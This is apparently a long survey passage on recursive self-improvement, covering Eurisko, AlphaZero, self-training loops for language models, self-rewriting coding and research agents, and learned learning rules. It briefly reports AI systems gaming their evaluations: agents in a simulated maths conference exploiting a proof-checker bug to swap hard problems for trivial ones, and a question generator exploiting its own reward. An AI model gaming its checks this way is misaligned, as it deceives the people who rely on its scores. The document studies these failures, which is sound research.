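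Useful changes were rarer for heuristics from the start, because many had conditions or actions more than a page long. Over six years Lenat broke them into dozens of small labelled parts, cutting the average piece of code from 60 lines to 3, and useful changes became common again. Eurisko did a little of this work itself. When its list of components for a computer chip grew too long, it split the list by type, such as gates and wires. It added about one new kind of label for every seven heuristics it found, but the idea of reorganising heuristics this way was Lenat's.

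Even then, Eurisko ran out of things to try in individual subjects. In one run on Traveller, this happened within days. In elementary mathematics, it produced 200 concepts worth keeping in 500 hours, including 11 valuable heuristics, but no powerful new heuristics specific to set theory or number theory. In 1984 Lenat turned to Cyc, his store of common-sense facts, because he thought a discovery program needed far more knowledge.

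The representation explanation is plausible, partly because Lenat's reorganisation seems to have worked. But Lenat drew this explanation from the same successes and failures it explains, and admitted that the argument was circular until someone tested it on new problems. Ken Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, came to a similar view while rebuilding Eurisko as a program called Cyrano, though he also noted that AM had not fulfilled its apparent promise.

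Other researchers doubted that anyone knew why AM had worked. Ritchie and Hanna (1984) complained that AM's techniques were obscure despite its impressive performance. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a success in its behaviour but a methodological failure, because nobody had run follow-up experiments to find out what caused its successes and failures. An obvious experiment would be to remove groups of heuristics and see which discoveries disappear.

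For decades outsiders could not run these experiments on Lenat's own code, because he had not published it. In *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, a programmer known as White_Flame reports finding both programs in a public Stanford archive in November 2023, after Lenat's death. Another enthusiast has since got Eurisko running with almost no changes, so the experiments are now possible.

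### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

In 2017 David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind built AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go from the rules and self-play, without any human games. Its single neural network took a board position and produced a probability p for each possible move and a value v, an estimate of who would win. The network started with random parameters, and training repeated the following loop.

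1. For each move, a search procedure explored 1,600 continuations, concentrating on moves that the network rated highly. This gave improved probabilities, π, based on how often the search had chosen each move.
2. The program played its move according to π, on behalf of both sides, until the game ended. The rules then gave the result z, which was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.
3. Training adjusted the network to reduce the error (z − v)² − Σ π log p, plus a small penalty on large parameters. The first term brings v closer to the actual result, and the second brings p closer to π.
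4. If the new network won more than 55 percent of 400 games against the best one so far, it took over the job of producing games.

The search improves on the network because it can follow a move that looks good far enough ahead to find the refutation. Training then teaches the network to predict some of the search's results directly, so the next search starts from better guesses. Samuel had used look-ahead to correct a scoring formula in much the same way, and had also replaced the old player's formula with a new player's when the new player won. But his formula had 16 adjustable weights on measures he had written himself, while AlphaGo Zero's network had millions of parameters and learned its own measures.

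After 36 hours, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016. After three days and 4.9 million games, it beat that version 100–0. The team then trained a network twice as deep for 40 days, and it won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, the strongest earlier version. On the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four, the larger system was rated 5,185 with search and 3,055 without. The search was therefore still far stronger at the end than the network it was training.

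AlphaZero, announced later that year, applied nearly the same method to chess and shogi as well. It kept training a single network and no longer tested each new version before using it. With 5,000 specialised processors generating training games, it overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, after four hours and Elmo, a leading shogi program, after two.

The learning algorithm stayed fixed, since the program could not edit its network design, search procedure or error formula. It also could not corrupt its own evaluation the way H59 had, because the rules of the game determined every result exactly. Applying the rules took almost no computation, so the program could generate as many correctly scored games as the hardware allowed.

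### A fixed algorithm and a self-modifying one

AlphaZero passed human level with a fixed algorithm, while Eurisko stalled despite being able to rewrite much of itself. This suggests that a reliable way to evaluate results matters more than the ability to self-modify. Eurisko's record gives some support for this. Lenat names Traveller and chip design as the two areas where it found both valuable concepts and useful heuristics. In both, a simulation could show whether a design worked. In mathematics, Eurisko could test a conjecture by calculating examples, but it had only its own heuristics for assessing whether a concept was valuable.

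Lenat held that automated discovery requires simulation or real experiments, and he recognized that a simulator limits what a program can discover. A program that experiments in a simulator built on Newton's physics might rediscover Newton's laws, but it will never find Einstein's. AlphaZero did not face this limitation because the rules of Go fully determine who wins.

Samuel's program shows, however, that a perfect judge is not enough. It had one in the rules of checkers, and it used an early version of the self-play loop, but it stayed below master level. In the 58 years between Samuel's paper and AlphaZero, hardware became vastly faster, and researchers developed backpropagation, deep networks and the search method that AlphaZero used. Comparing two programs this different cannot show how much each advance contributed. The comparison does count against the idea that Samuel's method needed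 only more tuning, since playing longer would not have added to the program's 38 hand-written measures.

For the handover reading, Eurisko is the only direct test, and it is a weak one because it was a single program on early 1980s computers, and its developer both ran it and judged the results. He blamed its failed edits on Eurisko's poor grasp of programming, which is much less of a problem for current AI systems.

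The self-play loop could still matter for human-level AI if it worked outside games. Mathematics is the easiest extension, since a proof checker can replace a game's rules, as in DeepMind's later AlphaProof. Most intellectual work has no exact judge, so developers have to train one, and the system can learn to exploit the trained judge's errors.

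## Experiments with models that learn from their own output

A language model can produce its own training data, much as AlphaZero did by playing against itself. Most experiments of this kind use the same loop:

1. The model writes several answers to each question.
2. A judge scores them. The judge can be an answer key, a program, another model or the model itself.
3. The training program keeps the good answers.
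4. It adjusts the model's parameters to make similar answers more likely.
5. The updated model goes back to step 1.

Training a model on its own output changes the model and not the learning algorithm, so it isn't recursive self-improvement in the strict sense. But researchers have done it many times, often until the model stopped improving, and these experiments provide most of the evidence on plateaus.

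### From STaR to J-Zero

Eric Zelikman and colleagues built an early form of the loop, STaR, in 2022. The model wrote out its reasoning for each question, and the program kept as training data any reasoning that ended in the correct answer. When the model got a question wrong, the program gave it the answer and prompted it to write reasoning that led there, so hard questions also produced training data. People had to supply every question and answer, and reasoning that reached the right answer by luck stayed in the training set.

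Later systems removed the human inputs. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Weizhe Yuan and colleagues had a model score its own answers out of five, then trained it to prefer its highest-scoring answers to its lowest. Absolute Zero, which Andrew Zhao and colleagues built in 2025, also generates its own questions. These are small programming puzzles, such as predicting a program's output, and running the program gives the correct answer.

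R-Zero (2025), by Chengsong Huang and colleagues, starts with two copies of one model, a questioner and a solver. The solver answers each question several times, and its most common answer counts as correct, so R-Zero does not need the program. The questioner gets the highest reward when about half of the solver's answers match the most common one. This reward is meant to favor questions that are neither too easy nor too hard.

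In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero for ten rounds and found that it eventually made the model worse than it was at the start. Their version, R-Quest, adds two checks. Before the loop begins, they train the solver to recognise invalid questions, such as those with contradictory conditions. During the loop, a frozen copy of the original model compares each new question with eight others, and the questioner gets no reward for a repeat.

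*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) also handles tasks with no single correct answer, such as creative writing. It trains a judge alongside the questioner and solver. The judge learns from pairs of answers in which one should be better because of how the system produced it. For example, an answer assembled from solutions to smaller subtasks should beat one written in a single attempt. In round one, however, an outside model preferred the assembled answer only 21 percent of the time, though this later rose to 70 or 80 percent. In the early rounds, the judge relied on another kind of pair, which compared the solver's answer with the questioner's.

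| System | Starting model | Judge | Gain | When gains stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | GPT-J, 6 billion parameters | Answer key | Common-sense questions: 37% to 72.5% (ordinary fine-tuning: 60%) | Developers trained until scores levelled off |
| Self-rewarding models | Llama 2, 70 billion | The model itself | Wins against GPT-4 Turbo: 9.9% to 20.4% | Still rising at the third and last version |
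| Absolute Zero | Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | Python interpreter | Maths and coding average: up 10.2 points | One continuous run; a 3-billion version levelled off after about 200 steps |
| R-Zero, run by Li and colleagues | Qwen3, 4 billion | Majority vote | Maths average: 46.2 to 49.1 | Peaked at round 3; down to 34.6 by round 10 |
| R-Quest | Qwen3, 4 billion | Majority vote, plus checks on questions | Maths average: 46.2 to 51.9 | Highest at round 10, but nearly flat after round 5 |
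| J-Zero | Qwen3, 4 billion | Judge trained in the loop | Checkable tasks: up 9.5 points; open-ended tasks: up 11.2 | Still rising at round 10, the last |

R-Quest's result looks more like a stable plateau than continued growth. Its best score in the first five rounds was 51.64, and another five rounds raised that by only 0.28 points. J-Zero is a better candidate for continued growth, but about two-thirds of its gain on open-ended tasks came from one test, AlpacaEval, in which an AI model compares answers. On the hardest prompts of another test, its score rose only from 2.5 to 4.8. Ten rounds is also a short run, and Chu and colleagues lacked the resources to test models above 8 billion parameters.

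### The gap between generating and verifying

The loop needs a judge that can tell better answers from worse ones. The *generation–verification gap* measures how much the judge adds:

gap = (share correct among kept answers) − (share correct among all answers)

Suppose a model is right 40 percent of the time, and its judge accepts 80 percent of right answers and 30 percent of wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the judge keeps 32 right ones and 18 wrong ones, so 64 percent of the kept answers are correct. The gap between that and the model's original 40 percent is 24 points. If the judge accepted right and wrong answers equally often, the gap would be zero and the model would have nothing to learn from the selection.

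A model can sometimes judge its own work usefully because checking an answer is often easier than producing one. For example, multiplying two numbers is much easier than finding the factors of their product. But the gap between checking and producing can close as the model improves. When Chu and colleagues froze J-Zero's judge, the system kept pace with the full version for three rounds and then levelled off. They think the solver had reached the limit of what the judge could distinguish.

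Tom Schaul, a researcher at Google DeepMind, set out more general conditions in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* (2024). He argued that a system closed to outside input can keep learning if:

- its feedback is informative and matches what its developers want;
- its experience is broad enough;
- it has enough capacity, meaning parameters and compute.

These experiments include likely failures of feedback, experience and capacity. J-Zero's frozen judge stopped giving informative feedback. R-Zero's experience narrowed as the five most common question types grew from 17 percent of its training set in round one to 69 percent in round five. Absolute Zero's smallest model levelled off while larger ones kept improving, which suggests that the smallest lacked capacity.

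Feedback is probably the hardest condition to meet for human-level AI, because it has to cover nearly all intellectual work. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and ranked sources of feedback from formal proof checkers, the strongest, down to a model's unaided evaluation of itself. They observe that systems with stronger sources of feedback have shown stronger self-improvement. They base this on their reading of the literature, not a measured correlation, but it fits the loops above fairly well.

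Even a strong judge may not stay reliable. Genewein and colleagues warn that a system under enough pressure to score well will find whatever its judge fails to check. They describe a simulated mathematics conference in which AI agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent discovered a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group. Some agents reported the cheating and organised a boycott, but they had no power to stop it.

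This is part of the evaluation problem, for which Genewein and colleagues suggest two remedies. AI could generate new tests automatically, which would supply them faster but would not solve the problem of making them general. Researchers could also evaluate AI on open-ended goals such as scientific progress, which are hard to exhaust but give slow and infrequent feedback.

### How a majority vote entrenches errors

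R-Zero's majority vote is an attempt to get a judge for nothing. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question five times, and each answer is independently right with probability 0.6. The majority is right if at least three answers are:

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68

The vote is therefore right 68 percent of the time, and training on it should help. On a question where each answer has a 40 percent chance of being right, the vote is right only 32 percent of the time, and training on it makes the model worse.

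Suppose that training brings the model up to the vote's accuracy each round. Its accuracy on the first question rises from 60 percent to 68, 81 and then 95, while its accuracy on the second falls from 40 percent to 32, 19 and then 5. On a test with equal numbers of both kinds of question, its average stays at 50 percent. Its answers become far more consistent, which makes the model look more confident, but its errors are now much harder to correct.

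The damage depends on wrong answers coinciding. If they never did, as can nearly happen in arithmetic, two matching right answers out of five would win the vote, and the model that is right 40 percent of the time would be right 66 percent of the time with voting. So majority voting can work well for a model whose mistakes vary from one answer to the next, but it reinforces mistakes that the model repeats.

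R-Zero's decline was more extreme. Li and colleagues used a stronger model, GPT-5.6-Sol, to check samples of its questions and answers. The share of valid questions fell from 76.5 percent in round one to 39.5 percent in round five. The filter for moderate difficulty lowered the share further, to 27.6 percent, probably because answers to a meaningless question tend to vary, as they do for a hard one. By round ten, R-Zero's majority answer was right on just 2 percent of its valid questions.

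Li and colleagues tested whether the invalid questions were causing harm by having GPT-5.6-Sol repair the 507 invalid ones in a set of 1,273 training questions. Training on the repaired set gave an average score of 49.9, compared with 46.5 for the original, so invalid questions explain part of the decline. R-Quest kept its questions mostly valid, but by round ten its majority answers were right on only 55 percent of them, which may be why its gains flattened.

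Other researchers have found similar failures. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) reports that scores can rise and then collapse even on a fixed set of tasks, and describes earlier work in which models learned to ignore the question and give a stock answer. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) cites a study that traced a plateau in long self-play runs to a question generator exploiting its own reward, a problem much like the one Lenat had with Eurisko's H59.

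### Model collapse and the reply

In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated *model collapse*, the decline that can follow when each generation of a model trains on text generated by the previous one. Rare material disappears first. If a fact appears in one document in a thousand and the model generates a thousand documents, there is a 37 percent chance that none of them contains it. The fact is then missing from the next generation's training data, and nothing in the loop can restore it.

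Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied the same year that this depends on throwing the old data away. When they kept the original human data and added each generation's output to it, the models did not collapse. They also proved the point for a simple linear model. If new data replaces old, the error after n generations is n times the error after one. If the data accumulates, the total can never exceed

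1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … ≈ 1.64

times the first error, however many generations follow.

The reply seems right, and it removes the argument that training on machine-made text must ruin a model. However, it only shows that there is a limit to how much worse the model gets. To improve, a model needs new data that is better than its ordinary output. Genewein and colleagues suggest search and long reasoning, since a model can use a lot of computation to find a good answer and then train on it. They also point to the enormous number of interactions with users, but these provide new data from people, so a system that depends on them isn't improving alone.

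### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Of the ways models learn from their own output, reinforcement learning with checkable answers has improved current models the most. If it only makes existing abilities more reliable, then pretraining on human text limits what a model can do, and more rounds of reinforcement learning won't raise that limit.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with a measure called pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is right. For a model that succeeds with probability p on each attempt,

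pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts has a 92 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts. Reinforcement learning might raise its success rate to one in two, which would be an enormous gain in practice, but by this measure the model already had the ability before that training.

That is mostly what Yue and colleagues found. The trained models did better than the base models they started from when each had one attempt at a problem, but the base models overtook them when each had tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percent more problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses did not explain this, since the base model had produced valid reasoning for 24 out of 25 of the hardest arithmetic problems it solved. Training on a stronger model's answers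 did add new abilities, but a system improving alone has no stronger model to learn from.

This result is unsurprising given how the training works. It compares several attempts at the same problem and reinforces the better ones, so if every attempt fails, it has nothing to reinforce. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the model therefore learns nothing from the problems that most need new reasoning, and argues that a curriculum, or some other outside structure, can get it past them.

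The main counterevidence came from longer training. In 2025, researchers at Nvidia published ProRL, a method they used to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks. They periodically reset the reference copy that keeps the model from drifting too far. They reported that the trained model could solve some problems on which the base model failed every time.

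Tests in 2026 mostly support Yue and colleagues on mathematics. *What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of practical training work, reports that a base model solved 20 of 30 problems within 64 attempts and the trained version solved 19. The developers cancelled a longer run because of this result, but a difference of one problem is weak evidence, and they had not tried ProRL's method. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school-level problems that a model seemed able to solve only after training, but the base model solved all 29 when allowed 64 attempts each. However, the study also found that longer training added modest gains in reasoning.

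The broadest test, *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026), compared 20 released models with their starting points on physics and mathematics. Under tight length limits, much of the gain came from finishing answers in time, and most of the rest came from being right more often. Problems that the starting model had got wrong in all eight attempts added at most 2.1 percentage points to the gain. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only the trained models had solved, and only about five held up. The comparison included a later version of ProRL, whose entire gain on physics came from finishing in time, but not the logic puzzles on which ProRL's developers had reported some of the model's clearest new abilities.

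Some of the changes, however, go beyond making the model more reliable. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a base model write solutions to competition mathematics problems, but substituted the trained model's token wherever the two models' first choices differed. These substitutions occurred at about 4 percent of positions and recovered 90.5 percent of the gain from training. Making the base model favour its own most likely solutions gave no such gain on these problems. Training had changed a few decisions, and the base model rarely made the better choice on its own.

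Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to combine skills in new ways. In *Primitives and Paths* (2026), researchers taught a model two functions, f and g, but withheld every example of f(g(x)). The model then learned the combination through reinforcement learning, and the skill of combining carried over to new settings. Many human discoveries combine known ideas, so this kind of gain could matter a great deal for the handover reading.

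The most useful result for settling the dispute comes from much smaller models. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on simple puzzles so that the researchers knew exactly what each model had seen. The models had to learn when to stop trying a familiar tool and switch to another, and the researchers controlled how rare that switch was in the training data.

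Whether a model learned the switch depended on how many groups of attempts were likely to contain at least one success. With about 35 such groups, half the runs learned it; with about 80, nine in ten did. If the chance of success per attempt is p and each group has N attempts, the expected number is

(number of groups) × (1 − (1 − p)ᴺ)

With one success in 10,000 attempts and groups of 16 attempts, a run would need about 22,000 groups to produce 35 successes. When the switch was rare enough, none of 90 runs learned anything. When the researchers gave similar runs four or eight times the budget, 15 of 20 succeeded. The successful models also applied the switch to objects on which they had almost never tried it. Larger models may need a different number of groups, but the experiment shows how a short study could find a seemingly firm limit that a longer study could exceed.

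Evidence as of late 2026 suggests that ordinary reinforcement learning mainly makes rare successes common. It can also combine skills in new ways and, with enough attempts, turn a very rare success into a general skill, but it cannot reinforce a success that never occurs. It is still unclear how much more large models can gain from long and varied training.

The distinction between better reliability and new ability may matter less than it seems for reaching human level, because on long tasks the first can look like the second. A model that gets each step right 95 percent of the time will complete a 100-step task less than 1 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step, it will succeed 37 percent of the time. The upper limit on ability may also be high, since Genewein and colleagues list hundreds of AI-written mathematical manuscripts among the recent results of leading systems. The base models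 behind those results are not public, so outsiders cannot test how much of the ability came from pretraining.

### What has restarted stalled loops

Researchers have got past these plateaus in several ways, but usually by restarting from the original model with a changed design. That is weaker evidence than a stalled system resuming progress would be.

More compute helps only while the feedback is sound. It was enough in the puzzle experiment of Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues because the right action was rare but possible. Showing the same 400 problems eight times instead of once raised the number of successful runs from one in ten to all of them. Extra rounds made R-Zero worse, because each round added more bad questions and answers.

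*SPADE* (2026) reports that a system called PasoDoble, which draws its questions from an outside knowledge base, kept improving beyond the point where R-Zero stalled. The new data helped, but people wrote most of it, so the system did not supply the missing input itself.

The evidence is strongest for better verification, and the systems produced part of that improvement themselves. The accuracy of R-Quest's solver at recognising invalid questions rose from 65 to 73 percent during the loop. When Li and colleagues froze this check, the gains were smaller. J-Zero produced the comparisons that kept its judge improving. But R-Quest's initial training used labels from GPT-5.6-Sol, and J-Zero's judge began as a reward model that other developers had trained. People also decided what both systems should check and how.

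In another survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) conclude that some systems have improved the way they produce later updates in limited settings, but that no study has yet shown reliably accelerating self-improvement. None of the loops described here detected its own stall and chose a remedy. Li and colleagues did that for R-Zero, but they gave much of the work to an AI, GPT-5.6-Sol, which sorted the questions into types, found the invalid ones and repaired them. The researchers themselves suspected the questions and designed the experiment that confirmed their suspicion.

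## Experiments with AI agents that rewrite code and learning rules

The self-training loops changed a model but not the human-written procedure for improving it. Other experiments let AI systems rewrite an agent's scaffold, edit a model's parameters directly or search for new learning rules. These experiments come closer to recursive self-improvement because such changes can alter the part of the system that makes the improvements.

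Liu and colleagues point out that higher task scores don't show that a system has become better at making improvements. In a fair test, the old and new versions of the system each try to improve the same starting agent, using the same amount of compute. Researchers then score the resulting agents on held-out tasks, which played no part in choosing the changes. If the agent starts at 40 percent, and the old version raises its score to 50 while the new version raises it to 55, the new version is the better improver. Few studies have run this comparison.

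### Agents that rewrite their scaffolds

The scaffold is the easiest part of an agent to change. It is ordinary code, which language models write well, and trying out a new version requires no training.

An early example is the Self-Taught Optimizer, which Zelikman and others built in 2023. They started with an improver, a short program that prompted a language model for better versions of other programs and returned the best one. They then ran the improver on its own code and scored each new version by the quality of the programs it produced, which is close to the right test of self-improvement. On small algorithmic tasks, the improver got better over successive rewrites with GPT-4 and worse with the weaker GPT-3.5.

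Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, applied the idea to a complete coding agent. They dropped the original Gödel machine's demand for proof and tested each change on coding tasks instead. The first agent was a frozen language model with two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. The system then repeated this loop 80 times:

1. A selection program picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
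2. The parent reads the logs of its own test results and proposes a feature to add.
3. It writes the feature into its own code, which creates a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts a set of coding tasks. If it runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive.

The archive keeps agents with poor scores because one of them may have a feature that becomes useful several generations later. A version without the archive, in which each agent built only on the latest one, produced worse results.

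On SWE-bench, a set of real bugs and feature requests from Python projects, the best agent's score rose from 20 to 50 percent. On Polyglot, which has exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The agents had given themselves better editing tools, ways of handling long contexts and a step for reviewing candidate solutions.

The researchers also ran a control in which the original agent wrote every change, and it reached only 39 percent on SWE-bench. This suggests that the improved agents were also better at making improvements. But the evidence is indirect. The comparison gave both versions the same number of attempts, not the same compute, and the SWE-bench scores came from the benchmark that had guided the search.

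The design also assumes that an agent that gets better at coding gets better at modifying itself. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, also from 2025, expresses a similar hope that gains in coding would compound over later steps. The assumption is reasonable for coding agents, since modifying an agent is a coding task, but an agent with a high score may still produce poor descendants. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor called the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which evaluates an agent by how well its whole line of descendants performs.

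AIDE², which the start-up Weco announced in July 2026, rewrites an agent that does AI research. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes its two nested loops. In the inner loop, a research agent works on tasks such as training a model or writing a faster heuristic for a combinatorial puzzle. In the outer loop, a second agent reads the code and grades of earlier research agents and writes a new version.

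Two precautions make the results more convincing than most. The research agent sees only a public score, while whether the new version is kept depends on a private score from other data. Each task also has a fixed budget in dollars, so an agent can't raise its score just by spending more.

In eight days without human help, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites, of which the system kept seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 of an agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. Two further runs kept two and four rewrites. The final agent also did better than the starting one on four held-out benchmarks:

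| Benchmark | Starting agent | Final agent | Weco's human-engineered agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench: programming contests | 1,536 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| MLE-Bench: machine learning competitions | 0.678 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| FML-Bench: machine learning research code | 15.0% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| WeatherBench 2: a physics-based forecasting model | 0.262 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

The lead over the human-engineered agent is clear on ALE-Bench but within the margin of error on MLE-Bench and FML-Bench. The large lead on WeatherBench 2 comes from three runs of a single task.

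One of the changes addresses plateaus. The starting agent always built on its highest-scoring solution, so it could use its whole budget refining one approach. The final agent switches between five strategies, such as cautious edits and aggressive rewrites. Every fifth step, it continues the best solution so far under a different strategy, which can restart a stalled search without discarding good work. The final agent also replaces the full history in its prompts with a short summary, which made prompts about 50 times shorter on two of the benchmarks and left more of the budget for new attempts.

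These are sensible engineering changes, and the system found them without human help. But the rule for choosing between strategies is a standard method from 2002, so the result is evidence that AI can recombine known methods, not that it can find a missing breakthrough.

### Two direct measurements

During the eight-day run, the human-engineered agent did all the rewriting, so the run does not show that the improved research agents had become better at improving agents. Srikanth and colleagues tested this separately in what they call the ignition test. They put AIDE₄₇, an agent from step 47 of the run, in charge of the outer loop and compared it with the human-engineered agent. Each made three 50-step runs, starting from the same research agent.

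The average final grades were 0.780 for AIDE₄₇ and 0.782 for the human-engineered agent. AIDE₄₇ got close to its final grade in about 20 steps, while the human-engineered agent took about 40. Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive because each agent had only three runs, and more would have cost too much.

The comparison also lacks a baseline, because the stripped-down agent that AIDE₄₇ descends from was never run in the outer loop. The rewrites may have turned a weak improver into one about as good as two years of engineering had produced, or the stripped-down agent may already have been that good. Running it there would help show which is true.

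Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, measured the ability to improve more directly. An improver gets k attempts to produce a better agent for some task, and its score is

imp@k = (test score of the best new agent) − (test score of the starting agent)

The improver cannot change during the measurement. The researchers set k to 50 and chose the task of grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems, which had played no part in developing the improvers.

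The original improver had a median score of zero. Improvers that a customised Darwin Gödel Machine had developed on two other tasks, judging research papers and designing rewards for a simulated robot, also had median scores of about zero. Whatever those improvers had learned about improving agents did not carry over to mathematics.

The Darwin Gödel Machine cannot edit the human-written part that turns test results into instructions for the next change. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues suspected that this part limited the system, so they built a version, the hyperagent, that can rewrite it too. After developing on the same two tasks, hyperagents made large gains on mathematics grading. In a further experiment, nearly all the benefit came from the improver carried over from those tasks, and very little came from the task-solving code. The hyperagents had added a lasting memory of earlier attempts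 and a record of which changes had worked.

This is the clearest case so far of a system becoming a better improver and keeping that ability on an unfamiliar task. However, the starting grader scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, so an improver that had learned to fix formats could score well without being much better at anything harder. Fifty attempts may also require different amounts of compute for different improvers. The language model and the tests stayed fixed, as did the rule for choosing parents in the main experiments. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say they have not established self-accelerating improvement. That would require imp@k to keep rising over successive generations.

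### The cost of checking

Most of these systems have to run every candidate to find out whether it is better, which takes a lot of computation. Zhang, Li and Wang (2026), in *The RSI Tax*, counted the tokens agents used to improve themselves, including failed attempts, separately from those they used on their tasks. For three systems that search for better scaffolds or skills, checking candidates took between 74.8 and 93.6 percent of the self-improvement tokens. All three used more tokens to improve themselves than to do their tasks.

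A much simpler method matched or beat the accuracy of all three systems in each setting, using about two-thirds fewer tokens in total. After every four tasks, the agent revised one short page of notes about its recent failures, without comparing candidates or running extra tests. Its accuracy was on average 4.7 percentage points higher than that of an agent that learned nothing, and it used 3.6 percent more tokens.

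The task sequences were short, with at most 89 tasks, which puts methods that use many tokens at the start at a disadvantage. In one setting, the system Meta-Harness used 184 million tokens on the tasks themselves, compared with 214 million for the agent with notes, but it had also used 578 million on improving itself. If it could stop improving and keep saving tokens at that rate, it would need about 19 more sequences of the same length to offset those 578 million. A company that runs millions of similar tasks might well find that worthwhile.

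The result matters more for recursive improvement, where each new version must pass its own tests. If checking takes 80 percent of the budget, reducing the rest to zero would allow only 1.25 times as many rounds. To speed up the loop much further, a system would have to learn to check candidates using fewer resources, for example by predicting which ones aren't worth testing.

A fixed benchmark can also stop being informative, as J-Zero's frozen judge did. The University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) reports that self-editing agents often stall for this reason, and describes a method for overcoming the problem. Because agents may also game their scores, developers increasingly hide the tests that determine which changes are kept.

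### Models that change their own parameters

A better scaffold cannot give the underlying model new knowledge. In 2025 Adam Zweiger and colleagues at MIT built SEAL, in which a model writes its own training material. After reading a passage, the model writes a "self-edit", such as a list of facts implied by the text. Ordinary fine-tuning on the self-edit then changes the model's parameters. An outer loop of reinforcement learning rewards the self-edits that lead to the best results, so the model learns to write more useful ones.

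The researchers tested a model with 7 billion parameters on questions about passages it could no longer see. It answered 32.7 percent correctly with no update, and 39.7 percent after training on the passages and self-edits it wrote before any outer-loop training. After two rounds of the outer loop, training on its self-edits raised the score to 47.0 percent, slightly higher than training on material written by the much larger GPT-4.1.

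This is a modest success by the test for a better improver. The model became better at preparing its own training, which roughly doubled the gain from one update, from 7.0 points to 14.3. But people designed both loops, and the system has to fine-tune and test a model to evaluate each self-edit. After a series of updates, the model also began to forget what it had learned from earlier ones.

In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) went further by having a model edit its own parameters, or weights, without training. They gave the model its graded answers on mathematics problems and let it write code to inspect and change the parameters. In each session, it could run itself up to 20 times to compare the edited version with the original. The software blocked every standard training method, so any new values had to come from code the model wrote.

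In one session, a model with 27 billion parameters noticed that most of its failures were answers that never ended. It compared its internal activity during finished and unfinished answers, and found a direction, u, along which they differed. It then changed two matrices in one layer by the rule

W ← W − 0.05 u uᵀ W

This removes 5 percent of what the matrix W adds to the model's activity along that direction. Accuracy on 490 held-out problems rose from 57.2 to 58.3 percent.

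Fan and colleagues then ran eight sessions with an extra check on reserved problems before the model could submit an edit. The model withdrew its edits in five sessions and submitted them in three. The best edit, which raised one setting by 0.5 in every layer of a certain type, improved accuracy by 6.6 points.

Smaller models from the same family did badly. The 2-billion-parameter model made no edit. The 4-billion model added random noise to its parameters, could then solve none of its test problems, and eventually withdrew the changes. The 9-billion model submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5 percent to zero. These results could mean that the ability appears only above a certain size, but Fan and colleagues ran very few sessions with the smaller models. In SEAL, a model with only 1 billion parameters learned to direct its own updates on simple puzzles, perhaps because fine-tuning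 handled the difficult step of choosing the new values.

Fan and colleagues report that accuracy "only rises" over the eight sessions, which is true of the best edit available after each session. But every session started from the original parameters, and no edited model went on to edit itself, so the experiment cannot show that improvements compound or that the model gets better at improving itself. The gain came largely from finishing answers within the token limit, much like the gains from reinforcement learning that Yang found under tight limits. The edits made the model's existing ability more usable, and nothing suggests that they taught it any new mathematics.

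### New learning rules and faster training

For the handover reading, the most relevant experiments are those in which a machine searches for a better way to learn. In 2025 Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind published one in *Nature*. Researchers have usually written reinforcement learning rules by hand, but Oh and colleagues had a second neural network produce one:

1. Many agents play different games, and the rule network sets the targets towards which each agent adjusts its predictions and behaviour.
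2. The system measures how much reward the agents earn after learning in this way.
3. It adjusts the rule network so that future agents will earn more.

The resulting rule beat the leading hand-written ones on the 57 Atari games used to develop it. It also did very well on games that weren't used to develop it, so its usefulness wasn't limited to Atari.

This weakens the claim that only people can find new learning algorithms, because a machine found one that works better than the ones people designed over decades, at least in games. But people chose what information the rule could use and what kind of output it could produce, and within those limits the search was ordinary optimisation. The rule made agents better at games, and those agents did not go on to design learning rules. Nobody used the rule to run the next search, so the experiment does not show whether it would have improved that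 search.

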